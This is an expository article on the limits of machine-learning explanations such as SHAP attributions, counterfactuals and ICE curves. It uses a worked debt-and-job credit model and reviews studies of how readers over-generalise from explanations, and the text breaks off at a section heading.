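# Helping readers see the limits of a model's explanation

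## What a model explanation shows and what it leaves open

A machine-learning model is a function that a computer has fitted to past examples. It takes facts about a case (its inputs, or features) and returns an output, such as a credit score or the probability of a disease. Many models are too large for anyone to follow step by step, so researchers have developed methods that produce explanations. An explanation gives a person an account of why a model produced an output or how it behaves.

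A local explanation is about one output, such as why an applicant received a particular score, while a global explanation is about the model's behaviour across all cases. Both have to leave out most of the model, because an explanation as complicated as the model would be no easier to follow.

The scope of a model's explanation is the set of conclusions it supports. A reader who draws a conclusion outside that scope makes an out-of-scope inference. The conclusion may be true, but the explanation doesn't support it. An out-of-scope inference from one or a few cases to a general rule is an over-generalisation. In experiments, people have made such inferences from explanations that contained no mistakes.

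Feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves are three common forms of local explanation. An invented credit model, small enough to check by hand, shows which conclusions each one supports.

### The debt-and-job model

Imagine a lender that looks at two yes-or-no facts. Let d = 1 for an applicant with high debt and 0 otherwise, and let s = 1 for an applicant with a steady job and 0 otherwise. Then

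Score = 60 − 20·d·(1 − s)

The lender approves anyone who scores 50 or more. The four combinations of debt and job are equally common among applicants. The product d·(1 − s) equals 1 only for applicants with high debt and no steady job, who score 40. Everyone else scores 60, so the average score is 55.

Here, the effect of debt on the score depends on the job. Most of the misreadings below come from this interaction.

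For this model, the formula is a complete global explanation. Nobody can understand a large neural network by reading its formula, so its users have to rely on partial explanations.

### Feature attribution

A feature attribution divides one prediction among the model's inputs. One widely used method, SHAP, is based on the Shapley value from game theory (Lundberg and Lee, 2017, *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*). The Shapley value splits a joint payoff among the players who earned it. In SHAP, the players are the inputs, and the payoff is the gap between one applicant's score and the average score.

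The calculation starts from total ignorance about the applicant, when the best guess is the average. Reveal the inputs one at a time and note how far the expected score moves at each step. The size of a step depends on the order, so go through every possible order and take the mean. That mean is the input's Shapley value. In symbols, let F be the set of all inputs, S the set already revealed, and v(S) the expected score given the values in S. The attribution for input i is

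$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq F\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the inputs in S come before i. With two inputs there are two orders, so each step gets a weight of one half.

Applicant A has high debt and no steady job. Applicants with high debt score 40 or 60, or 50 on average, so revealing A's debt first lowers the expected score from 55 to 50, a step of −5. Revealing that A has no steady job then lowers it from 50 to 40, a step of −10. In the other order, the job accounts for −5 and the debt for −10. Averaging over the two orders gives (−5 − 10)/2 = −7.5 for each factor. Together they account for the 15 points between the average score of 55 and A's 40.

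Applicant B has high debt and a steady job. With debt first, the steps are −5 for debt (55 to 50) and +10 for the job (50 to 60). With the job first, they are +5 for the job (55 to 60) and 0 for debt. B's attributions are the averages across the two orders, −2.5 for debt and +7.5 for the job. The same arithmetic gives the attributions for the other two applicants.

| Applicant | High debt | Steady job | Score | Attribution to debt | Attribution to job |
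|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | yes | no | 40 | −7.5 | −7.5 |
| B | yes | yes | 60 | −2.5 | +7.5 |
| C | no | no | 60 | +7.5 | −2.5 |
| D | no | yes | 60 | +2.5 | +2.5 |

A common way to turn local attributions into a global ranking is to drop the minus signs and average them over all cases. Debt and the job then each get 5.

Splitting the score like this has a good mathematical justification. Lundberg and Lee show that only one additive method has all three of these properties: the attributions add up to the prediction, absent inputs get no attribution, and an input's attribution never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes more. But these properties don't cover what would happen if the applicant changed something, which is often what an applicant wants to know.

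Suppose A reads "debt: −7.5" and expects that clearing the debt will add 7.5 points. It adds 20, which raises A's score from 40 to 60 and changes the refusal to an approval. The attribution is smaller than this effect partly because the calculation compares A with average applicants, half of whom have high debt. It is still smaller when A is compared only with applicant D, who has a steady job and no high debt. The steps for debt are then 0 in one order and −20 in the other, so debt gets −10. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) point out in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* that the effect of the actual change is only one of the differences that go into the average.

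B's debt has a negative attribution, even though clearing it would leave B's score at 60. All of the −2.5 comes from the ordering that puts the debt before the job. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that exact Shapley values can be non-zero for inputs that are irrelevant to a prediction. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) defines an input as relevant if it occurs in at least one irreducible rule that guarantees the output. B's only such rule is "steady job, therefore 60", so debt is irrelevant. Debt still ranks last in this small model, but *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* proves that with Boolean (yes-or-no) functions an irrelevant input can outrank a relevant one.

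In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove a theorem about the gap between an attribution and the effect of a change. The theorem covers every attribution method that is "complete" and "linear", including SHAP. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the prediction and the average prediction. It is linear if, when a model is a sum of one-input functions, each input gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone.

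As one input moves near the applicant's value, the model's output might respond in different ways, such as rising or falling. If the class of possible models contains certain piecewise linear functions, as ordinary neural networks do, and some comparison cases lie outside that neighbourhood, then for any two such responses the class contains a model of each kind with identical attributions. A reader who sees only the attribution cannot tell the two models apart. A statistical test based on the attribution would have specificity no greater than 1 − sensitivity, which is no better than a coin toss.

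That is a worst-case result, which would matter less if bad cases were rare, so Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages. For a simple family of one-input polynomials, they calculate that the attribution's sign disagrees with the model's slope at least a quarter of the time. On eight standard datasets, with neural networks trained in the ordinary way, SHAP came close to random guessing when used to tell whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature at all.

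Linear models are the exception. When their inputs are independent, an attribution equals the input's weight times the difference between the applicant's value and the average. A reader who knows both values can work out the weight, unless the values are equal, and then the effect of any change. The attribution's sign alone doesn't show whether raising the input would raise the output, because an applicant with a below-average value on an input with a negative weight also gets a positive attribution.

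A better attribution method could not remove the problem for every model. *Attribution-based Explanations that Provide Recourse Cannot be Robust* (2022) proves that for some continuous models, no attribution method can both guide a person towards a different outcome and vary continuously from one applicant to the next. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend instead deciding exactly what you want to know, then running the model repeatedly on changed inputs. For A, that means entering the same application with d = 0 and reading off the result, 60.

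The attributions also depend on who else applies. Suppose three quarters of applicants held steady jobs instead of half, and debt was equally common among applicants with and without steady jobs. The average score would be 57.5, and A's attributions would be −6.25 for debt and −11.25 for the job. The different comparison group alone would make the two attributions unequal. The formula and A's circumstances would be the same, and either change would still add 20 points to A's score.

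When inputs are correlated, there is also a choice about how to calculate the expected score v(S). It can be an average over real applicants who share the revealed values (the conditional version), or over artificial applicants made by combining the revealed values with other people's remaining values (the interventional version). Kumar and colleagues work through the difference, which disappears when the inputs are independent, as debt and job are here. If we add a third input that always equals debt and that the formula ignores, the conditional version gives A about −3.3 for debt, −3.3 for the copy and −8.3 for the job, while the interventional version gives −7.5, 0 and −7.5. Both sets are arithmetically correct and add up to −15, but they would lead readers to rank the inputs differently.

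### Counterfactual explanations

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the inputs that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a lender that refused a loan to an applicant who earned £30,000 but would have approved it if the applicant had earned £45,000. Under the paper's definition, all other variables stay constant and the change is ideally as small as possible.

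A has two counterfactuals: A would have scored 60 either without the high debt or with a steady job. Each changes one input and leads to approval, so nothing in the model makes one better than the other. If the lender shows only the first, A may conclude that debt was the only reason for the refusal, and may spend two years paying off a loan when a steady job was within reach. Wachter and colleagues expected several counterfactuals to exist in many situations and suggested giving a diverse set that takes into account what the person can change.

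Approved applicants can have counterfactuals as well. B would have been refused without the steady job, and no other single change would have led to refusal. This counterfactual does not mention debt, yet B's job matters only because B has high debt. D, who has none, could lose the job and still score 60. A counterfactual describes one way to reverse the decision and does not rank the inputs by importance.

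### ICE curves

An ICE curve shows how the prediction for one case changes as one input varies and the others stay fixed. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues, 2013) introduced these curves to correct a weakness in an older global display, the partial dependence plot, which averages all the individual curves.

A curve for a yes-or-no input has just two points. A's curve for debt falls from 60 without high debt to 40 with it, while B's stays flat at 60. The average curve over all applicants falls from 60 to 50, but no applicant would lose ten points, because half would lose 20 points from high debt and the other half would lose none.

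Averages can be even more misleading. Goldstein and colleagues simulated 1,000 cases in which the outcome rose with an input for about half the cases and fell with it for the rest. The partial dependence plot for a standard model fitted to this data was nearly flat, as if the input hardly mattered, but the curves for individual cases sloped clearly up or down.

Unlike the attribution, an ICE curve shows how a particular applicant's score changes when an input changes, but only for one input at a time. A's curve for debt shows a possible gain of 20 points, and so does A's curve for the job. Adding both gains to A's score of 40 gives 80, which the formula never produces. With both changes, A scores 60, the same as with either alone.

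### Three kinds of out-of-scope inference

The most familiar error is to generalize from one case to all cases. The rule "high debt subtracts 20 points" fits A's curve but is false for B. B's attributions are 7.5 for the job and 2.5 for debt, while over all applicants both are 5. A reader who concluded from A's equal attributions that debt and job matter equally overall would be right, but only by luck, since the same reasoning from B's attributions would fail. The opposite error is also possible, because the global tie doesn't show how debt and job compare for B. One can measure how widely a local finding applies, for instance by its precision and coverage.

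Readers can also mistake an explanation for the answer to a different question about the same applicant. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi (2026) distinguish four questions people ask about an individual score and identify which explanation can answer each.

| Question about one applicant | Feature attribution | Counterfactual explanation | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which inputs had the biggest impact on this score? | yes | no | no |
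| Did this input's current value push the score up or down? | yes | no | no |
| Would a higher value raise or lower the score? | no | no | yes |
| What change would bring a different score? | no | yes | yes |

The debt-and-job model supports most of this. Reading an attribution as the effect of a change understates A's gain and predicts a gain for B that does not exist. Reading a curve as a contribution is also wrong, because B's curve for debt is flat but the attribution is −2.5. Two cells need a qualification. A's counterfactual shows the direction of debt's effect, but only because debt has just two values here. For an input such as income, a counterfactual gives only one other point, and the score could rise or fall beyond it. The "yes" for ICE curves in the last row holds only for single changes. All nine interviewees in that study assumed that the effects from several curves can be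 added up, which works when inputs do not interact but would have given A the impossible 80.

Kumar and colleagues use a model with one input to show that an input's contribution to the output doesn't tell you what changing that input would do. The model is f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², where x follows a bell curve around 0 and the average output is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets an output of 2, and since x is the only input, its attribution is the whole difference from the average, +2. Although the attribution is positive, raising x would lower the output, because 2 is already the maximum. At x = 2, the output is 1.

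The remaining error is to mistake a statement about the model for a statement about the world. This lender's formula would have approved A without the debt, but it can't establish whether clearing the debt would make A more likely to repay. In Wachter and colleagues' account, a counterfactual describes what the decision depended on, and that dependence "need not reflect reality". Their example is someone who trusts a person for being a Capricorn. "If you had not been a Capricorn, I would not have trusted you" may accurately explain that trust, but it is not evidence that Capricorns are trustworthy.

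Other factors also tend not to stay constant. A change of career usually also changes income, and Wachter and colleagues suggest calculating such changes together so that the counterfactual describes a realistic situation. The lender may also replace its model before A applies again.

A reader can make all of these errors at once. Someone might see A's "debt: −7.5" and conclude that paying off debt makes people better borrowers. That reader has applied A's result to people in general, mistaken debt's contribution to the score for the effect of changing the debt, and equated the score with creditworthiness.

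### Misread explanations and unfaithful ones

The figures so far have all been correct, and the problem was what a reader inferred beyond them. An unfaithful explanation is a different problem because it describes the model incorrectly.

A common shortcut is to approximate a complicated model by a simple sum. For the same lender, the best-fitting sum over the four applicants is 65 − 10·d − 10·(1 − s), so high debt and the lack of a steady job each subtract 10 points. It gives A 45, B and C 55 each, and D 65. With the pass mark at 50, the sum reproduces all of the lender's decisions but gets every score wrong. A reader who takes it exactly as written, without over-interpreting it, will believe that B loses 10 points through debt, when B actually loses none.

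Unfaithful explanations can also be deliberate. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate against real applicants but behave differently on the unrealistic input combinations that one version of SHAP feeds to a model. The resulting explanations made the models look fair.

Researchers who study how people misread explanations try to use explanations that describe the model accurately. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of logistic regressions and decision trees, which are simple enough to inspect directly, so that a reader's wrong answer could not be the fault of an inaccurate explanation. They also distinguish the information an explanation conveys from the information it leaves unspecified, and a reader can interpret what it conveys perfectly while inventing the rest.

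It is not always clear whether an explanation is wrong or only misread, and B's −2.5 for debt is a hard case. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* counts such a value as an incorrect measure of importance, on the view that an input with no bearing on a prediction should get zero. One can equally say that −2.5 is a correct average of two steps, −5 and 0, and that the mistake is reading it as the difference debt made to B. The second view fits how the formula defines the number. But a loan applicant, who sees "debt: −2.5" and not the formula, would struggle to read it that way. If most people would misread a method's correct output, the method needs either clear wording beside that output or a replacement.

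Running the model on the relevant inputs and comparing the results with the explanation's literal claim usually shows whether the explanation is unfaithful or the reader has gone out of scope. If the claim is false, as "debt costs B 10 points" is, the explanation is unfaithful. If the claim is true but the reader's further conclusion is false, the reader has gone out of scope. Stating the scope can help with the second problem but not the first, because a reader who stays within the stated limits of an unfaithful explanation will still believe something false about the model.

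## How readers go beyond what an explanation says

The readers in the debt-and-job example were imaginary. Researchers have since studied real readers and found that they often go beyond an explanation without noticing. The evidence is clearer on how often this happens than on why.

### An experiment with four kinds of explanation

In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan and colleagues tested separately whether people understood what an explanation showed and whether they noticed what it left open. The 200 participants were British crowd workers, and 79% reported little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. Each participant saw predictions from a model that used health measurements, such as glucose and body mass index (BMI), to classify patients as at high or low risk of a chronic disease. For about half the participants, the model was a logistic regression, which turns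 a weighted sum of the inputs into a probability. For the rest, it was a decision tree, which predicts through a series of yes-or-no questions.

Every participant saw four kinds of explanation. Feature importance was a bar chart of how much the model relied on each input overall. A decision surface showed how one patient's prediction would change if two inputs varied and the rest stayed fixed, like an ICE curve with a second input. The other two were a counterfactual explanation and the model structure, meaning the equation or the tree. Each explanation concerned a different patient and disease, so participants couldn't apply what they had learned from one to the next.

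For each explanation, participants judged one statement that it settled and one that it left open. For example, a decision surface for BMI and glucose shows whether raising a patient's glucose to 135 would change the prediction, but not whether these two are the most influential of the seven inputs for that patient. Participants could answer "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation", and the last was the correct answer for every statement left open.

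| Explanation | Correct about what it showed | Recognised what it left open |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual explanation | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures follow from the coefficients in the paper's statistical analysis, starting from the 39% for counterfactuals.

Participants were worse at recognising the limits than at reading the content for all four explanations. On three of the four, they recognised limits less than a third of the time, which is the rate expected from picking one of the three answers at random. They leaned towards definite answers, choosing "cannot infer" for fewer than two of the eight statements on average when it was correct for four.

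Xuan and colleagues also conclude that explanations which are easy to understand are more misleading, but the support for this is weaker. Only counterfactuals differed significantly from the other explanations in how often people saw the limit. Feature importance and decision surfaces did not differ significantly from the model structure, though people found the model structure much harder to read. Participants who understood more of the content were not significantly better or worse at spotting what was missing.

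Each explanation also had only one open statement, so an apparent difference between explanations could have come from the statements instead. For feature importance, the statement was that raising BMI and one other measurement would raise the predicted risk of diabetes, which many people would believe without looking at a chart.

One comparison avoids this problem, because the decision surface and the counterfactual in the decision-tree half of the experiment came with the same open statement, that BMI and glucose were the most influential inputs for this person. Going by the paper's coefficients, the odds of recognising that the explanation left this open were about 2.3 times as high with the counterfactual as with the decision surface, so the form of an explanation seems to matter. Participants rated counterfactuals as less detailed than any of the other explanations, which may have made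 them more likely to look for gaps.

### What a description of purpose does not do

The recognition rates were low even though every explanation in the experiment came with a short, accurate note about its purpose. The note for feature importance said that the explanation "shows how important each biomarker is overall according to Model D". The note for the decision surface said that the other inputs stayed unchanged.

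With a note like "this shows overall importance", readers still have to work out that the chart doesn't show whether a higher value raises the risk, and most participants didn't. Because everyone had a note, we can't tell from the experiment whether the notes helped a little or not at all. But it does show that a correct description of what an explanation is for may leave most readers unaware of what it isn't for.

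### Confidence and education

For all four explanations, when the explanation settled a statement, participants who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly. When the explanation left a statement open, participants who didn't recognize this were more confident than those who did. That difference was significant for feature importance and model structure, but not for the other two explanations.

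Some of this reversal may come from the question itself, since choosing "cannot infer" means admitting that you don't know something, and a person might report low confidence for that reason alone. Even so, a presenter can't identify the readers who have gone beyond what the explanation says by asking how sure they are.

More educated participants recognised slightly more of the limits. A background in science or technology helped people read the content but had no significant effect on whether they noticed what was missing. Only seven participants claimed even moderate knowledge of machine learning, so the experiment provides little evidence about experts.

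### A repetition with loan applicants

A second experiment found much the same thing in another domain. In *Explanation Navigator*, Xuan and colleagues (2026) analysed answers from 316 people who interpreted a neural network's scores for credit-limit applications. Most had help from a chatbot, but two comparison groups of 54 had only an explanation and a brief note about what it communicated.

The group with feature attributions answered 67.6% of the answerable questions correctly and recognised 28.7% of the unanswerable ones. The group with ICE curves recognised only 16.4% of the unanswerable ones. The problem persisted when the subject changed from health to credit and the model from a transparent one to a neural network. But this isn't an independent replication, because the research team overlapped heavily with the first and used a similar question format.

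### How people reach unsupported answers

Interviews can show how people arrive at wrong answers, which a quiz alone can't. Before the credit experiment, Xuan and colleagues interviewed nine people who had once applied for a credit card and had no training in machine learning. The model had given an imaginary applicant, Alex, a score of 31. In the first stage, interviewees studied a feature attribution, a counterfactual explanation and a set of ICE curves for Alex, one at a time, for two minutes each. After each one, they used only that explanation to answer the previous section's four questions about an individual score, and described how they had reached each answer.

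Readers were generally right about what an explanation showed. When it didn't contain the answer, they tended to assume something about how the explanation worked and derive an answer from that assumption.

| Explanation | Unsupported conclusion | Interviewees, out of nine | What they assumed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature attribution | Whether a higher value would raise or lower the score | 4 | The sign and size of a contribution show what a change would do |
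| Feature attribution | What Alex should change to score 50 | 3 | The sign of a contribution shows which way to move the input |
| Counterfactual explanation | Which inputs had the biggest impact | 7 | The smallest change involves the most important inputs |
| Counterfactual explanation | Whether an input's current value pushed the score up or down | 4 | An input that has to rise must have lowered the score |
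| Counterfactual explanation | Whether a higher value would raise or lower the score | 1 | The effect continues in the same direction |
| ICE curves | Which inputs had the biggest impact | 9 | The size or shape of a curve shows importance |
| ICE curves | Whether an input's current value pushed the score up or down | 6 | The position on the curve shows the contribution |
| ICE curves | How other applicants' scores would respond | 9 | Everyone's curves look like Alex's |

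Readers have some reason to make these assumptions. One interviewee noticed that the curve for on-time payments was the steepest and concluded that this input had influenced Alex's score more than any other. In the debt-and-job model, ranking the inputs by steepness would give the same order as their attributions for all four applicants. This method fails when someone has an average value on the steep input, because in a linear model with independent inputs, an average value gets an attribution of zero, however steep the curve.

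An input that has to rise for an applicant to be approved may already be raising the score. For example, an applicant may gain points from an above-average income, and earning even more may still be the smallest change that leads to approval. The assumption that such an input must have lowered the score also works some of the time, so people have little reason to doubt it.

Other researchers have seen people read attributions the same way. In *EUCA* (2021), a study of which forms of explanation suit ordinary users, all the participants understood feature attribution intuitively. One participant, thinking about her health, liked it because "you could target the biggest factors". She was treating each factor's contribution to a prediction as a guide to what would happen if she changed it.

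The interviews are good evidence of how people reason, but not of how common each mistake is. Nine people is a small sample, and the questions may have encouraged unsupported answers. Asking which three inputs had the biggest impact suggests that the explanation contains this information. But the wording of the questions can't fully explain the unsupported answers, because participants in both experiments could answer that the explanation didn't give this information, and most didn't choose that answer.

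### Leaky explanations

Xuan and colleagues call explanations that people misread in this way "leaky explanations", after the "leaky abstractions" of software development. In software, an abstraction lets a programmer use something without knowing how it works, and it leaks when a hidden detail starts to matter. For example, a program might treat a file on a remote computer as though it were on the local disk, which works until the network fails.

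An explanation also leaves out details of how it was produced. Readers of an ICE curve don't need those details to see how the score would change as one input varies. But the curve compares hypothetical values of that input while holding the others fixed, and doesn't divide the current score among the inputs. Readers who don't know this have to guess whether the curve also shows how important the input is.

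On this account, a limited explanation causes trouble only when someone uses it to answer a question outside its scope. The reader has to make an assumption because the explanation has left something out, and a cognitive bias may influence which assumption they make.

The decision surfaces in the 200-person experiment are a good example. Xuan and colleagues picked the two inputs on the plot at random from those the model used, but told participants in the note only that the inputs were "selected". Participants often took them to be the most influential. People usually mention what matters in conversation, so it was reasonable to think these inputs had been chosen for their importance. Even a careful reader could not have learned from the plot that the choice was random.

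This theory is still loose. Every explanation hides something, so almost any misreading can be described afterwards as a leak. But researchers can test its prediction that readers will draw fewer unsupported conclusions if someone tells them the relevant hidden detail. Just giving readers more explanations should help less, and in the later stages of the interviews it did not reliably correct people.

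### The illusion of explanatory depth

Psychologists had described a similar overconfidence before anyone looked for it in readers of AI explanations. In *The Misunderstood Limits of Folk Science*, Rozenblit and Keil (2002) studied how well people think they understand the way things work. According to *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026), a paper on people who ask language models for advice, the study found that people feel they know how a bicycle or a zip works until they are asked to explain it in detail, and then their confidence collapses. Rozenblit and Keil named this the illusion of explanatory depth.

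In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021) looked for the same illusion in people without technical training who read additive local explanations, the family that includes SHAP. Participants felt they understood the model less well once the researchers examined their understanding. According to *Irresponsible Counselors*, they also did poorly at predicting the model's decisions in new cases. They had over-generalised from explanations of individual predictions to beliefs about the whole model.

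*Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (2025) calls this illusion the key bias behind such misunderstandings. The illusion explains why readers don't look for a gap, since people who feel they understand have no reason to. It explains less well what they then conclude, because overconfidence alone wouldn't lead all nine interviewees to look for importance in the shape of an ICE curve.

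In the bicycle studies, asking people to explain a bicycle made them notice that they couldn't. The interviewees also had to explain every answer, but they rarely concluded that the information was missing. Perhaps they could fall back on a plausible assumption about the ICE curve, whereas people explaining a bicycle run out of things to say. If so, asking readers for their reasons will expose some misunderstandings but not those that rest on a plausible assumption.

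*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a literature review, describes research on "knowledge shields", the arguments some learners use to preserve an oversimplified view when they meet evidence against it. Beliefs that support each other are especially hard to change. That is a reason to prevent an out-of-scope inference, if possible, before the reader builds on it.

### Explaining as a cause of over-generalisation

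Explaining may itself encourage people to over-generalise. *The Hazards of Explaining* (Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder, 2013) reports two experiments in which people learned to sort examples into categories. Explaining led learners to search for broad patterns. This usually helps people learn, but it hindered them when the patterns had exceptions.

An interviewee who generalizes from Alex's curve to everyone's is also looking for a broad pattern. In a model with interactions, exceptions to such a pattern may be as common as the cases that fit it, as they are for debt in the debt-and-job model.

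But the learners in those experiments produced explanations themselves, whereas readers of a feature attribution are given one. We can't assume that reading an explanation has the same effect as producing one. The interviews are closer to the original experiments because participants had to justify every answer, which may have made them more inclined to find a general rule. Participants in the 200-person experiment weren't asked for reasons and still went out of scope. So asking people to explain their answers might make the problem worse, but the problem also occurs without it.

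### Readers with technical training

Data scientists also go beyond what an explanation supports, so a lack of technical knowledge cannot be the only cause. In *Interpreting Interpretability* (2020), Kaur and colleagues studied how data scientists use two common tools, the SHAP package and a tool that fits generalised additive models, which are sums of one curve per input and so are relatively easy to inspect. They interviewed six data scientists about problems they met in their work, watched eleven others try to uncover such problems with the tools, and surveyed 197 more to see how widespread the difficulties were. Xuan and colleagues summarise the outcome as widespread misuse.

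Collaris and colleagues (2022) found that practitioners' expectations of feature attributions did not consistently match the assumptions behind the methods. Such assumptions affect what an attribution means. For example, a data scientist who doesn't know whether the software's version of SHAP uses conditional or interventional averages (see the previous section) can't tell whether a non-zero attribution means that the model uses the input.

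Training may also change the kind of mistake people make. Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2021), in *The Who in Explainable AI*, compared 96 students on a university AI course with 53 online workers who had no background in AI or programming. Everyone watched videos of three robots fetching supplies across a field of rolling boulders and a river of lava. The robots took identical actions and differed only in how they explained them. One gave reasons in everyday language, one just announced each move, and one displayed unlabelled numbers. These were Q-values, the program's estimates of the future reward from each possible action.

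The AI students found the robot with the numbers less understandable than the one that announced its moves, but ranked it as more intelligent. Many took the numbers as a sign of a proper algorithm. They also thought the numbers would help them diagnose faults, even when they didn't know what the numbers meant. A Q-value can show that the program rates one action above another, but not how it arrived at that rating. A few students worked out that the robot would take the action with the highest value, and fewer still guessed what the values represented.

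Participants without an AI background also put too much faith in the numbers, for a different reason. One wrote of NR, the robot with the numbers, "Because I could not understand [NR's] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". As a group, they didn't rank NR above or below the other robots for intelligence, but on every other measure they preferred the robot that announced its moves. They took its announcements as confirmation that it was working properly, a purpose the researchers hadn't intended.

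Ehsan and colleagues suggest that both groups relied on mental shortcuts, such as associating mathematics with intelligence, instead of analysing each explanation. This fits the quick judgements their participants made about robots better than it fits the credit interviews, where participants had time to study each explanation and reasoned step by step to the wrong answer. Thinking more slowly doesn't help readers much if they start from a false assumption about the method.

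The comparison is limited because students on an AI course are not experienced practitioners and may differ from online workers in many other ways. Ehsan and colleagues also collected rankings and written reasons, which measure what people thought of the explanations, not how well they understood them. Even so, their results cast doubt on the idea that technical education will solve misreading. A broader survey of user studies, *Towards Human-centered Design of Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2024), reports an advantage for experts. One study it covers found that novices gained less from explanations and were more likely to feel satisfied with them without good reason. Experts may therefore misread explanations less often, but presenters shouldn't assume that they will.

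### Readers' habits and explanations' omissions

Two kinds of evidence suggest that readers' habits are a cause. People overestimate how well they understand bicycles and zips, where no chart or attribution has misled them. Also, people who read the same explanation do not all misread it. Four of the nine interviewees used an attribution to predict what raising an input would do, and the other five did not. Something missing from the explanation can't account for this difference.

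But the same people behave differently with different explanations, and their habits can't account for this difference. For the four questions about Alex's own score, the interviewees drew 15 of the 18 possible unsupported conclusions from ICE curves, but only 7 of 18 from attributions. The comparison groups in the credit experiment also recognised the limit less often with ICE curves, although the overall analysis found no significant difference between the two types of explanation. The most persuasive evidence is that readers recognised the limit more often with a counterfactual than with a decision surface when they were judging the same statement.

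These results suggest that readers tend to fill gaps in an explanation, and that the explanation affects which gaps they fill and what they fill them with. The explanation seems easier to change than the readers' tendency. Education made only a small difference to whether people recognised limits, and data scientists still misuse explanations of a kind they work with. But the person who presents an explanation can at least say how it works, or choose a form that readers misinterpret less.

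Readers' existing beliefs about the subject may be a third cause. Someone who thinks that a high BMI causes diabetes may call a statement about BMI "true" without using the chart, and anyone who has applied for credit will have ideas about which factors matter. Such readers would appear to have misread the explanation when they had ignored it. Both experiments used real health or credit measurements, so some of the errors they counted may have come from existing beliefs. A new experiment could separate these errors from misreadings by replacing familiar inputs with invented ones, so that readers could only get an answer from the explanation.

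## Working out and recording how far an explanation holds

Someone has to work out where an explanation stops holding before a presenter can tell readers. Sometimes knowing how the method works is enough. An ICE curve, for example, can't be used to divide the score among the inputs, whatever the model. Other limits depend on the model and the people it scores. A lender can't tell from the formula in the debt-and-job model whether A's refusal is typical of applicants with high debt, because that depends on how many of them have steady jobs.

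### What to write down

In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2018) compare simplified explanations of machine-learning models with the approximate models that scientists use. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering but breaks down at very large and very small scales. Physicists can use it safely because they know where it breaks down. People who receive a simplified explanation of a machine-learning model usually don't know the explanation's limits. To trust it, they need to know where it is reliable, where it breaks down and where its behaviour is uncertain. Mittelstadt and colleagues conclude that local approximations explain reliably only if someone documents these limits and the recipient understands them.

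The simple sum matched all of the lender's decisions but none of its scores. A record that called it "reliable for all applicants" would be accurate for decisions but not for scores, so the record has to state which question the sum answers as well as which cases it covers. Nobody knows whether the sum will still match the decisions after the lender updates its model.

The record also has to include the comparison behind the explanation. An attribution method compares an input's actual value with some alternative, and the choice of alternative can greatly change the result. Mittelstadt and colleagues give the example of an image classifier. If the method compares each pixel with plain grey, the grey parts of the picture seem to have no effect. If it compares the picture with a blurred copy, only fine texture seems to matter, as though the classifier ignored colour. Similarly, a loan model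 that requires a valid salary can't score an applicant whose salary is missing, so the method has to substitute another salary, and it isn't clear which one.

### Fact sheets for explanation methods

*Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2019) provides a template for documenting explanation methods. It has 36 entries under five headings: what a method can be applied to, how people interact with it, how usable its explanations are, how safe it is, and how its designers validated it. About a quarter of the entries concern scope.

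They filled in a sheet for LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), another widely used attribution method. LIME generates artificial cases around the one it is explaining, runs the model on them, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the closest cases most. The weights in that sum are the explanation.

| Entry | What it records | What the LIME sheet records |
|---|---|---|
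| Breadth | Whether the explanation covers one prediction, a subgroup or the whole model | One prediction |
| Caveats and assumptions | Conditions such as independent inputs | For tables of data, the software groups values into ranges before sampling, so the artificial cases spread wider than a true neighbourhood |
| Causality | Whether the explanation describes causes | Not causal, and no direct guide to action |
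| Soundness | How closely the explanation matches the model | Measure the error near the case, near the closest decision boundary and over the whole dataset |
| Completeness | How well the explanation carries over to other cases | Does not carry over |
| Context | The conditions under which it holds, its oddities and similar cases | Not applicable |
| Invariance | Whether repeated runs and similar cases give similar explanations | May be unstable, because each run draws new samples |
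| Quality | Sources of uncertainty, including the model's own confidence | Not considered |

"Completeness" here is not the adding-up property in the impossibility theorem.

The sheet describes LIME's weaknesses openly, and a data scientist choosing a method could learn a lot from it in a few minutes. Sokol and Flach define context as, among other things, whatever helps a reader see that a local explanation is only local, but they mark it "not applicable" for LIME because LIME's explanations don't generalise. This is odd, because readers of a local explanation are the ones who most need to see that it is local.

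The completeness entry is also too strict for some models. If a lender's formula were a simple sum, LIME's weights for one applicant would hold for everyone, though LIME has no way of showing that they do. Sokol and Flach suggest dividing the number of cases to which an explanation applies by the total, which could settle the matter for a particular explanation. That figure can't go in a general sheet about LIME, because it depends on the model, the data and the case.

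Sokol and Flach's practical advice is sensible. The people who design a method or write its software are best placed to fill in the sheet, but others can add to it later. Each sheet should have a version number and state whether an entry describes the theory or a particular piece of software, since the software can lack a property that the theory guarantees. However, the sheets are self-reported, and they offer no evidence for their suggestion that browsing the sheets would make explanations more transparent to the general public.

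### Records for one deployment

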